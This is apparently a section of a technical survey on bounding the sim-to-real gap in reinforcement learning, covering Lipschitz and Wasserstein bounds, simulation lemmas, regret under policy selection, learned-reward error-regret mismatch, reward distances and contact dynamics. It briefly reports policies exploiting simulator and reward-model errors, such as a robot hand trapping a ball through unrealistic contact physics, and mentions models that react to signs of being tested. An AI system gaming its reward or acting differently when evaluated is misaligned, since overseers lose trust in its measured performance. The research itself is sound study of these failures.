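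Maran and colleagues prove that the value function is still continuous in such cases if the state and action spaces are bounded. It is Hölder continuous, meaning it changes by at most a constant times d^α over a distance d, for some α below 1. This holds for any α below −log γ / log K. In their example this limit is about 0.75, although the paper prints 0.72.

For the car with K = 1.1, the limit on α is about 0.54, so a better simulator helps less. Cutting Δ from 1 centimetre to 1 millimetre lowers the lost reward only from 8.6 to 3.1, whereas for K = 0.9 the same improvement cuts the loss tenfold. The Hölder bound is too loose to help here. If offsets can range over one metre, even the best α gives a bound of about 210 on a change that cannot exceed 19.

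A run with a fixed number of steps needs no condition on γK, because the sum has finitely many terms. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) gives a Lipschitz constant for the best achievable value that equals the reward's constant times 1 + K + K² + …, with one term for each remaining step. This constant is finite but can be too large to be useful. With 100 steps left and K = 1.1, it is about 138,000 times the reward's constant.

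### How the policy enters K

K depends on the policy as well as on the physics. Suppose the next-state distribution changes by at most L_p for each unit of change in state plus action, and the policy's action distribution changes by at most L_π for each unit of change in state. Two states at distance d then lead to actions at most L_π·d apart, so the state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π)·d. One step can therefore stretch the distance by at most

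K ≤ L_p(1 + L_π).

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) proves this inequality. The study of smooth value functions is older. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Hinderer on the subject, and Maran and colleagues credit Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) with the condition γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015) used the resulting constant in work on improving policies by gradient steps. According to Maran and colleagues, Pirotta and colleagues also assumed that the policy changes at a limited rate when its parameters change.

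Maran and colleagues consider the condition very demanding and often unrealistic. One way to meet it is a discount factor well below 1, but practitioners usually choose one close to 1. Another is an L_p below 1, which would make all states converge whenever the same actions are taken. A third is a policy that hardly reacts to the state and so can control very little.

These objections apply to the product L_p(1 + L_π), which can be much larger than K. Suppose the car's next offset is its present offset plus a steering correction, so L_p is 1. A policy that steers back by a tenth of the offset has L_π = 0.1, so the product is 1.1, but K is 0.9 because the correction reduces any difference between two cars. A policy that steers away from the centre by a tenth of the offset has the same L_π and the same product, but its K is 1.1. Any reaction to the state raises the product, even one that reduces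 the difference between cars, so the product can't be used to tell a stabilizing policy from a destabilizing one. A useful bound for a feedback controller needs an estimate of K for the policy and the physics together.

The value function of an optimal policy can be Lipschitz even if the policy switches abruptly from one action to another, which makes L_π infinite. Asadi and colleagues prove this for value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates the value of each action from the best value available at the next state. If K is the largest stretch for any single fixed action and γK is below 1, the computed values have a Lipschitz constant of at most K_R/(1 − γK). L_π does not appear in this bound because the maximum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same condition to keep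 optimal value functions Lipschitz, with a single constant, as the environment changes.

The theorem of Asadi and colleagues also covers an update that takes the mean over actions. For the Boltzmann average, which weights actions exponentially by their value, they find only a larger bound that grows with the number of actions, so the theorem does not apply.

### Weighting errors by how often the policy meets them

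The bounds so far use the largest one-step error Δ, even if it occurs in a state that the policy never reaches. A sharper bound averages the error over the policy's occupancy measure.

To derive it, write D(s) = V_real(s) − V_sim(s) for the difference between the two value functions of the same policy. The rewards are the same in both worlds and cancel, so D(s) equals γ times the average of V_real over the next real state minus γ times the average of V_sim over the next simulated state. Now add and subtract the average of V_sim over the next real state. This gives

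D(s) = γ·E_real[D(s′)] + γ·(E_real[V_sim(s′)] − E_sim[V_sim(s′)]).

The last bracket is the error from a single step, and the term before it is the same difference D one real step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again adds up the one-step errors along a real run, with discounted weights. Let J be the whole-run score, the average of V over the starting states, and let d_real be the occupancy measure in the real world, normalized so that its weights add up to 1. Then

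J_real − J_sim = γ/(1 − γ) · E[E_real V_sim(s′) − E_sim V_sim(s′)], with (s, a) drawn from d_real.

This is an exact equation, with no Lipschitz assumption. Applying the inequality for a fixed scorer to V_sim at each state and action gives the bound

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ γ·L_V,sim/(1 − γ) · E[W1(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d_real,

where W1(s, a) is the distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions. Adding and subtracting the average of V_real over the next simulated state instead leads to

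|J_real − J_sim| ≤ γ·L_V,real/(1 − γ) · E[W1(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d_sim.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses the bound that combines the simulator's value function with visits in the real system. As and colleagues use the bound that combines the real system's value function with visits in the simulator. They apply it to costs and average it over a set of randomized simulators.

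An example by As and colleagues shows how much the weighting can matter. From a starting state, an action leads either to a state that incurs a cost of 1 at every later step or to one that incurs none, and the system stays there permanently. The reward equals the cost, so a policy that maximizes reward chooses the more dangerous of two actions. With the example's error parameter set to 0.05 and γ set to 0.95, that action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 in every simulator. The expected total cost is 10.45, which is exactly the permitted budget. In reality the probability is 0.6 and the expected total cost is 11.4.

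The costly and the free state are one unit apart and have values of 20 and 0, so the value function has a Lipschitz constant of 20. The one-step error is 0.05 at the start and zero afterwards. Using the largest error, the bound on the change is 19 × 20 × 0.05 = 19, which is the whole range of possible changes. But the policy is in the starting state only once, so the normalized occupancy measure gives that state a weight of 0.05. With this weighting, the bound is 0.95, which is exactly the difference between 11.4 and 10.45.

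### What the two weighted bounds leave unknown

With simulated visits, engineers know before any real trial which states and actions matter. They do not know the one-step distances or the Lipschitz constant of the real value function, which depends on real dynamics. As and colleagues state that estimating these two quantities takes data from the real system. Their method, SPiDR, uses the disagreement among simulators in place of the unknown penalty.

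If the bound uses the simulated value function, the constant is a property of the simulator, so engineers can study it there. But the bound then depends on which states and actions the policy visits in reality, and these are unknown. Running the policy in reality would reveal them, but it would also reveal the real score, making the bound unnecessary for that policy. The bound is more useful when real data from other policies already exist. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* assumes that the policy visits each state-action pair at most κ times as often as the pair appears in the data, and multiplies the average error in the data by κ. If the policy enters a region that is absent from the data, κ is infinite.

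The two papers also normalize the visit weights differently. The weights used by As and colleagues add up to 1, as above. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, they add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front is γ·L_V instead of γ·L_V/(1 − γ). Using γ·L_V with weights that add up to 1 would make the bound 20 times too small for γ = 0.95. Because that paper's weights add up to 20 at this discount factor, its κ is at least 20 even if the data match the policy's visits perfectly.

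Both proofs need small corrections before they are used to calculate a bound. As and colleagues measure the value function's rate of change using the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, but define W1 using straight-line distance. For a state with n coordinates, the sum can be as large as √n times the straight-line distance, so the bound needs either one metric throughout or an extra factor of √n. The other paper states its coverage bound under the assumption that the value function averaged over next states is Lipschitz, but its proof requires the value function itself to be Lipschitz. This condition is stronger because averaging over random next states can smooth out a jump.

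Even with correct constants, W1 counts differences that have no effect on the score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static can be far from reality in W1, yet predict every policy's score perfectly. The exact equation would give a difference of zero, because the value function does not depend on the static. The Lipschitz bound loses this information because it replaces the actual value function with the worst function of the same steepness.

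### The simulation lemma

Older results of this kind, known as simulation lemmas, use total variation instead of W1. In the version that *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves, rewards lie between 0 and R_max. With normalized visits it reads

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(s, a)], with (s, a) drawn from d_real.

The proof starts from the same exact equation. The value function's range is at most R_max/(1 − γ), so its average can change by at most this range times the total variation distance between the next-state distributions. The proof doesn't require the environment or the policy to be smooth, or any condition on γK.

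The choice of metric removes the condition. When any two different states are at distance 1, W1 equals total variation, and no step can increase the distance between two distributions, so K is at most 1. If we replace the average in the lemma with the largest one-step error, we get the value bound of Asadi and colleagues with K = 1 and K_R = R_max.

However, total variation does not depend on the size of a displacement. The lane-keeping car's simulated and real next positions are a centimetre apart, yet the total variation is 1. The lemma therefore limits the change in total reward to 380 points, although the reward can change by at most 19. For a bound of 1.9, a tenth of the largest possible change, the average total variation must be at most 0.005.

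Developers often fit a simulator by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and simulated transitions. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half this divergence. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.005 this way requires an average divergence of at most 0.00005. Halving the bound on the score means cutting the divergence to a quarter.

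Asadi and colleagues compared the measures on 100,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly generated model. When each state's reward was its number from 1 to 10, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, W1 indicated the error in value better than total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence did. It had no advantage when the rewards were random. The states and models were artificial, but the result agrees with the theory, in which W1 is informative only if nearby states have similar values.

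Random motion can combine the strengths of both approaches. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that the probability of ever reaching a target is Lipschitz without any discounting if, as the state changes, the next-state distribution changes at a limited rate in total variation and the available actions do not change abruptly. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, the same argument gives L_V ≤ K_R + γ·L_TV/(1 − γ), where L_TV is the rate of change in total variation under the policy.

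Suppose normally distributed sideways noise acts on the car at every step, in the simulator and in reality. Maran and colleagues calculate that shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by a distance h changes it by at most h/(2σ) in total variation. For K = 1.1 and σ = 0.5 metres, L_TV is at most 1.1 and L_V at most 21.9. The bound on the change in total reward is then 4.2, which is useful even though γK exceeds 1, but noise this large would push the car out of its lane. For σ = 0.1 metres, the bound is 20, which is vacuous.

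Noise may do less harm in other tasks. Maran and colleagues trained controllers with three learning algorithms on three simulated tasks (a pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker) and added noise to their actions. In at least seven of the nine combinations, performance did not drop significantly even when the noise was nearly half the range of possible actions.

### Reality as one of the simulators

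Another guarantee assumes that the simulator is exactly right for some setting of its parameters. Domain randomization, which trains a policy across many simulators with different physical parameters, makes this assumption tempting. As and colleagues describe the distribution of these parameters as a prior over the real system's unknown parameters.

If one of the simulators is identical to the real world, the real score of any policy lies between its lowest and highest simulated scores. This bound needs no metric, Lipschitz constant or one-step error, and it holds for systems of any K. An average over the simulators guarantees much less. Suppose lower scores are better, scores are never negative, and reality is one of 100 equally weighted simulators. The real score could then be up to 100 times the simulated average, because the policy may score zero in the other 99 simulators.

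The assumption fails when reality contains an effect that no parameter setting reproduces. For example, a simulator with adjustable friction but no model of tyre temperature may come close to a real car under every setting without ever matching it. In the example by As and colleagues, the preferred action has a cost of 10.45 in every simulator and 11.4 in reality. The real cost therefore lies outside the simulated range, and adding more simulators of the same kind would not help.

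The Lipschitz bounds hold even if reality is not in the collection of simulators. If the nearest simulator has a one-step error of at most Δ, the real score can lie outside the range of simulated scores by at most γ·L_V·Δ/(1 − γ), where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of either that simulator's value function or the real one. If reality is one of the simulators, Δ = 0. But simulation alone cannot measure Δ, so the assumption that reality is close to a simulator also needs support from outside the simulations.

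To justify their substitute for the unknown penalty, As and colleagues make such an assumption. They assume that the real next-state distribution has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from the average over all simulators. The simulators together must then give some probability to everything that can happen in reality, but they need not match it exactly. The paper's bound on the W1 distance contains a term proportional to ε, which remains however many simulated samples are drawn.

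When developers fit a simulator to real data, the corresponding question is whether any candidate simulator has the real dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* calls a set of candidates misspecified if none does, and argues that the choice of fitting method then matters more. Suppose the candidates are all deterministic, but reality combines predictable motion with random static on a television screen. A maximum-likelihood fit may distort the motion to match the static more closely. A fit that minimizes the largest error in any policy's score would ignore the static and reproduce the motion exactly.

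## Proofs for a policy chosen by its simulated score

The bounds so far assume a fixed policy. In practice, engineers search for a policy with a high simulated score, and each policy they try leads to different states and actions. The inequality for a fixed scorer holds for every policy, but the W1 distance between the input distributions changes with the policy, so a distance measured under one policy can be far too small for the next.

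*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. A barrier blocks the direct path in reality but is missing from the simulator. A policy learned from real data goes around the barrier, so its absence hardly affects the policy's simulated score. Training in the simulator then finds the direct path, and the new policy hits the barrier on the real arm.

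Selection also inflates the winner's simulated score when the simulator's errors are purely random. Suppose 100 policies have the same real score, and the simulator's errors for them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. The highest simulated score is then about 0.125 too high on average. The choice does no harm here because the policies are equally good, but anyone who relies on the winner's simulated score will overestimate its real score.

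### At most twice the largest gap

Let G be the largest sim-to-real gap of any policy in the class that engineers search. Let π̂ be the policy with the best simulated score and π* the one with the best real score. The regret of π̂ is the real score lost by using it instead of π*. Adding and subtracting the two simulated scores gives

J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂)
= [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π*) − J_sim(π̂)] + [J_sim(π̂) − J_real(π̂)]
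≤ G + 0 + G = 2G.

The middle bracket is at most zero because no policy scores higher than π̂ in the simulator. If training stops at a policy whose simulated score is η below the best, the bound becomes 2G + η.

Two invented braking policies show that the factor of two is necessary:

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Early braking | 0.79 | 0.89 |

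The simulator is wrong by 0.10 for each policy, but in opposite directions, so the real ranking is reversed. Engineers who choose late braking lose 0.19, just under the bound of 0.20. If the two simulated scores were closer together, the loss could be arbitrarily close to 0.20. But a simulated lead of more than 2G can't be reversed.

The bound is loose when the simulator makes similar errors for all policies. If it overstates every score by 0.10, G is 0.10 but the ranking is correct. The proof shows that the regret is at most the simulator's overestimate for π̂ minus its overestimate for π*, which is zero here.

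G must cover every policy in the search. For the lane-keeping car, the gap was at most 1.3 points for a closed-loop constant K of 0.9 and at most 3.8 for K = 1. A search over all policies with K up to 1 therefore has a regret bound of 7.6 out of 20 points, which is 3.8 for the chosen policy plus 3.8 for the policy that is best in reality. If the chosen policy has a K of 0.9, its term falls to 1.3 and the regret bound to 5.1. The other term stays at 3.8 because the best policy in reality is unknown and could have a K as high as 1.

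One response is to reduce G directly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues that strong optimizers inevitably exploit small simulator errors. It therefore treats fitting a simulator as a zero-sum game in which an adversary looks for policies that expose the simulator's errors.

### Learned rewards with low error and high regret

The same problem arises in a perfect simulator if the reward is learned. A reward model can have low average error on its data even though the policy that maximizes it has high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

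In this setting, a data distribution D gives each state-action pair a probability. Training produces a reward model whose average error under D is at most ε, as a fraction of the true reward's range. An optimizer then finds a policy that is optimal for this model. The policy's regret is measured as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst achievable total reward. D is safe for a limit q if the regret stays below q for every reward model that meets the error limit and every policy that is optimal for that model.

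Lukas (2025), the first author's summary of the paper, states the main results. If D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, there is always some ε above zero for which D is safe. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of total reward / range of single rewards) · min D · q,

where min D is the probability of the rarest pair. This condition is tight up to a factor of √2. The ratio of ranges is at most 1/(1 − γ), so ε has to be below about 0.7 · min D · q even in the most favourable case. With a million state-action pairs, min D is at most one in a million, and limiting the regret to 10% requires an average error below 0.00000007.

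For a given ε, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has a regret of at least q, and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under the data distribution D. A reward model could give each of these pairs the highest true reward and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be below ε, since each wrong entry is off by at most the full range of rewards. The bad policy would collect the highest reward at every step, so no policy would score better under this model.

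More data of the right kind can rule out one such policy, but not always all of them. If there are at least 1/ε policies with a regret of at least q, and no two of them share a state-action pair, then at least one of them has a probability of ε or less under any data distribution D, so every D is unsafe. For ε = 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. They must differ from the first action on, so this case needs a large action space. Lukas considers it realistic for chatbots, which can give the same harmful answer in very many styles.

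Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A small enough ε then guarantees lower regret than the reference policy's, provided that the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. But the mismatch can still occur if D gives very little probability to the pairs that a deterministic worst policy visits. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for language models, where the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their result applies when the reference policy gives low-reward answers a small enough probability.

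These results cover the worst case, so a single bad reward model makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many observed failures the mismatch explains.

### What a Lipschitz constant adds

The bad reward model above can be wrong on a few rare pairs and correct on all their neighbours. A Lipschitz constant prevents such isolated errors. Let the scorer f have constant L_f and the true reward r constant L_r, and suppose the two differ by at most e on a set of test points. If every input x lies within δ of some test point z, then

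|f(x) − r(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z) − r(z)| + |r(z) − r(x)|
≤ L_f·δ + e + L_r·δ = e + (L_f + L_r)δ.

This limit holds everywhere, including wherever an optimizer takes the policy. Any policy's total discounted reward changes by at most this limit divided by 1 − γ, and by the argument above, the regret is at most twice that bound.

Suppose a scorer for braking has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 per metre and the correct rating has a constant of 0.1 per metre. Their difference, the scorer's error, then has a constant of at most 0.3 per metre. Engineers check the scorer at stopping distances 20 centimetres apart and find errors of at most 0.02. Every stop between the first and last test points is within 10 centimetres of one of them, so the error is at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the score of a single stop is the whole objective, the regret is at most twice this error, or 0.1.

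A low average error can replace the checks at single points if the data are spread widely enough. If the average error is ε, in the units of the reward, and D gives probability at least m to the inputs within δ of any x, then at least one of those inputs has an error of at most ε/m. The error at x is then at most ε/m + (L_f + L_r)δ. This bound uses the probability of a neighbourhood instead of min D, so it works for continuous inputs, where a single point normally has probability zero.

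The number of test points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs 10 points for one input between 0 and 1, each in the middle of its own interval, and 10^10 points for ten such inputs. At one label per second, labeling 10^10 points would take more than 300 years, and halving the spacing would multiply the number of points by 1,024. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, δ is 0.05 for the original ten-input grid, and no other arrangement reaches the same δ with fewer points. With straight-line distance, the corners of the cells are about 0.16 from the nearest point, so the same grid gives a weaker guarantee.

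Real states and images may occupy only a small part of the input space, in which case engineers need far fewer test points. But the points must cover everything the optimizer can reach. For a policy trained in a simulator, this includes states that never occurred in the real data.

### Distances between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions input by input can also exaggerate their difference, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. Potential shaping does not change this either. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these additions is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can change because it depends only on the starting state s₀.

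Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance that ignores both changes, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·m̄,

where m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are drawn at random, independently of each other, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. Any shaping term cancels in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution D of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

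In one of their examples, two reward functions on a three-by-three grid have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but different ones when the agent may slip. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, although they would look equivalent to someone who only watched policies trained on the non-slippery grid. A reward model that produces good behaviour in the simulator may therefore produce bad behaviour under real dynamics.

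For finite state and action spaces, Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for reward R_B has a regret under R_A of at most

16·κ·‖R_A‖₂ · EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward. The coverage constant κ is like the one for simulator learning, but applies to single steps. At each step, the optimal policies for R_A and R_B make every transition at most κ times as often as it appears in D. Part of the proof is a factor-of-two argument like the one above, with the two rewards in place of the simulated and real scores.

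The bound depends heavily on coverage. If D is uniform, κ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. With rewards of size 1 and γ = 0.95, the total reward can vary by at most 40. With this κ, the bound is therefore vacuous unless the EPIC distance is below about 0.000003. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones, which lowers κ. But if the distributions leave out a state, its reward has no effect on the distance.

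For continuous spaces, they replace κ with a Wasserstein distance and assume that the rewards are Lipschitz. The accuracy bound for a fixed scorer explains why this works. With the true reward r as the label and the occupancy measure d_π of a policy π as the real inputs, it becomes

E_π|f − r| ≤ E_D|f − r| + (L_f + L_r)·W1(D, d_π).

This argument needs data only near the inputs that the optimized policy visits, whereas the covering argument needs it near every possible input. The visited inputs are unknown until the optimizer has finished.

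EPIC also evaluates rewards on random pairs of states, many of which are physically impossible transitions, where a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from an approximate model of the environment. This keeps the comparison closer to transitions on which the reward model was trained, and in the paper's simulated tasks DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC. But DARD depends on the quality of the transition model and is less informative about environments with different dynamics.

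### Actions the chosen policy never tries

Running the chosen policy in reality reveals the gap between its simulated and real scores, but not the same gap for the better policy that engineers rejected. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) builds a theory around this distinction. It splits the difference in value between the best policy and the one that is best in the simulator into two parts. The local part comes from states the deployed policy visits, and the reachability part comes from states it does not. Updating the simulator with data from the deployed policy eventually eliminates the local part, but the reachability part remains however long the policy runs.

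Their example is a programme that sends vans to test for HIV. A simulator fitted to past clinic data ranks the zones of a city by expected new cases. If the vans go only to highly ranked zones, the programme never learns whether a low-ranked zone has few cases or has simply had few tests.

Parikh and colleagues also divide the simulator's error by source. One part arises because past operators acted on information missing from the data, or because conditions have changed since. Randomized trials in the field can identify this part. Another part comes from a wrong functional form and limited calibration data, and in their framework further interaction with the real system does not reduce it. A third part comes from ignoring the system's hidden memory, and they treat it as negligible when the effects of past differences fade quickly.

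The loss from never trying an alternative can grow fast. In one construction, the simulator correctly ranks action A above action B at first. Each use of A makes B more rewarding but leaves A's own reward unchanged, so data from A don't reveal the change. If B starts 0.1 behind and gains 0.01 per step, it catches up after 10 steps. A policy that switches to B at step 60 earns 0.5 more per step than one that keeps using A, or 25 points more by step 109. Doubling the time after the crossing quadruples the loss. Refitting the simulator does not help, because every refit uses data from A alone.

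Any test that can detect such a hidden change must sometimes take the apparently worse action. Parikh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected loss from these trials when nothing has changed. If each trial then loses at least p, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate has an expected loss of at least 0.85p.

### Staying within what real data support

Engineers can narrow the search to policies for which the simulator is more trustworthy, instead of exploring further in reality. Yu and colleagues start with a policy, trained on real demonstrations, that turns an observation and a random input into an action. Their method, SCORE, freezes this policy and trains a second network in simulation to choose the input that would otherwise be random. In its pure form, SCORE can therefore make some actions more frequent but cannot produce an action outside the original policy's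 range.

They contrast this support constraint with a limit on the distance from the original policy. Suppose the original actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and only actions of at least a* earn a reward. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a policy within W1 distance ε of the original has a mean action of at most ε. Every optimal policy has a mean of at least a*, so the distance limit excludes all of them if ε is smaller than a*. The support constraint allows all of them.

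But the same example shows how weak a support constraint can be. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of actions, so its support excludes nothing. The optimizer can still choose a dangerous action that has a tiny probability, and such actions cause the failure in Fluri and colleagues' theorem on human feedback.

The guarantee for SCORE therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that reweighting the original policy's actions never leads to a state and action that are impossible in reality. The second is that if one policy scores at least as high as another in simulation, and both are feasible in reality, it also scores at least as high in reality. Under these assumptions, the policy within the support that is best in simulation is also the best of those policies in reality.

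The ranking assumption is strong because it requires any two feasible policies that both reach 100% in simulation to be equally good in reality. Yu and colleagues justify it by citing earlier work on simulators as evaluators. Whether measured rankings agree is a separate question. A weaker assumption, that the gap is at most G_s for all policies within the support, gives a weaker guarantee. The factor-of-two argument then limits the loss to 2G_s compared with the best of those policies. If a policy outside the support is better still, its advantage over the best one inside adds to the loss.

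Yu and colleagues tested SCORE on eight tasks with a multi-fingered robot hand. SCORE raised the average real success rate from 37.8% for the original policies to 89.9%, while the best alternative method reached 59.5%. Training without a constraint produced high simulated scores and harmful behaviour. In a ball-pushing task, the hand struck the table and trapped the ball in a way that worked only with the simulator's contact physics. In another task, it twisted a light bulb so hard that the stand came off the table.

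They also varied the strength of a penalty for departing from demonstrations. With a weak penalty, the policy learned a dangerous strategy, and with a strong one it kept the original policy's faults. The best setting reached a 60% real-world success rate on a task where the original policy reached 30% and SCORE reached 100%.

The version of SCORE that produced these figures also adds a small correction to each action, so its actions can fall slightly outside the support. The guarantee covers this version only if all actions within range of the correction are also feasible. The version without the correction did somewhat worse, but still better than the alternatives.

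The original data determined how much SCORE could improve. In a cube-grasping task, Yu and colleagues added either 40 more good grasps or 40 demonstrations of recovering from a failed grasp. The original policy did no better with the recoveries, but SCORE reached 100% with the recoveries and only 40% with the extra good grasps. When they changed the object to a carrot, SCORE reached 67% starting from a policy trained to grasp bottles, which sometimes pinched the neck of the bottle. It failed starting from a policy trained to grasp cups, which had no pinching motion to build on.

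## Cases in which the bounds fail or say nothing

Every bound so far multiplies a distance by a rate of change. If a tiny difference in the input can reverse the outcome, the rate is infinite, or so large that the bound is vacuous. This sensitivity may come from the physics, the feedback between policy and environment, the choice of metric, or a model that reacts to signs of being tested.

### Contact and impact

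Suppose a robot lowers a peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance on each side. At an offset of 0.99 mm the peg goes in, and at 1.01 mm it catches on the edge. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the Lipschitz constant is at least 50 per millimetre, and testing offsets closer to 1 mm on either side gives ever higher values.

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, describe a block that touches the ground with one corner. The block tips towards whichever side of the corner its centre of mass is on, so a slight shift can reverse the direction. They call contact nearly rather than fully discontinuous because real materials deform a little on impact. The rate of change may therefore be finite, but it is too high for a useful bound.

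They also simulated rolls of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, with three settings of contact stiffness. On average, the cube sank up to 12 mm into the ground with the hardest setting and 40 mm with the softest. The hardest setting is close to MuJoCo's default but far softer than most real objects, whose deformation is often invisible. Soft contact was much easier to learn. Networks trained on 5,000 hard rolls predicted the cube's longer-term motion worse than networks trained on 50 soft ones.

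Engineers can use a soft simulator's small closed-loop constant K in the bounds, but this does not avoid the problem because the one-step error Δ is then large. Suppose a real object hits a table at 1 m/s and stops within one time step, while the simulated object takes several steps to stop. Just after the impact, their velocities differ by most of 1 m/s, even if both come to rest in the same place. Δ includes this difference in full, but the average error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, can be much smaller because impacts take up few steps.

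A Lipschitz constant reflects the worst pair of starting states, but most starting states are far less sensitive than a block balanced on its corner. Parmar and colleagues ran the exact simulator from measurements that were off by about 1 mm and 1 degree. Over the next 337 milliseconds, the errors averaged about 4 mm and 4 degrees with the hardest setting, and 3 mm and 3 degrees with the softest.

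*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three simulators with 550 real tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table, after fitting each simulator's friction, stiffness and damping to the tosses.

| Simulator | Mean position error (share of cube width) | Mean rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
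| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The measured friction coefficient was 0.18, so the fitted values probably compensate for other errors in the contact models. The rotation errors had standard deviations of 20 degrees or more. In some tosses the simulated cube slid instead of bouncing and settled on a different face. A scorer that rates the cube's final position would give nearly the same score in those tosses, but one that reads the top face could be completely wrong.

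Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion of its pelvis well in the 50 milliseconds around landing. Errors were larger when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, perhaps because both simulators apply contact forces at single points, which cannot resist twisting. Acosta and colleagues conclude that simulators can be suitable for designing and testing controllers that involve impacts.

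*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) finds that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) notes that the tests of Bullet covered only cubes, not robots hitting their surroundings. It shows that an engine with rigid contact can also predict the velocities after such impacts. It checks these predictions by using them in a real robot's controller and comparing the feedback effort with the effort when the predictions are deliberately altered.

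### Smoothing by noise

Even when the outcome of a single attempt jumps, its average over random disturbances can vary smoothly. Suppose the peg's actual offset is the planned offset plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Moving the planned offset by h shifts the distribution of actual offsets by h, which changes the probability of success by at most h/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4·h/σ. If σ is 1 mm, the success probability therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4 per millimetre.

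The table assumes that the planned offsets in simulation and reality are 0.1 mm apart in W1.

| Noise σ | Limit on the constant, per mm | Limit on the change in success rate | Success of a perfectly centred peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | 40 | vacuous | almost 100% |
| 0.1 mm | 4 | 40 points | almost 100% |
| 0.5 mm | 0.8 | 8 points | 95% |
| 1 mm | 0.4 | 4 points | 68% |

The noise must have the same distribution in simulation and reality and be independent of the planned offset. Noise also limits performance. If the clearance were only 0.1 mm, noise of 1 mm would reduce the success rate of a centred peg to 8%. The bound would still guarantee similar success rates in simulation and reality, but both would be low.

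Engineers also add artificial noise, mainly because optimizers need gradients. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (2022) notes that averaging a function over noise makes it differentiable, limits how fast its gradient changes, and keeps it uniformly close to the original. That closeness fails at a jump, because any continuous approximation must be wrong by at least half the jump somewhere nearby. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) smooths stiff contacts and leaves the rest of the contact model unchanged.

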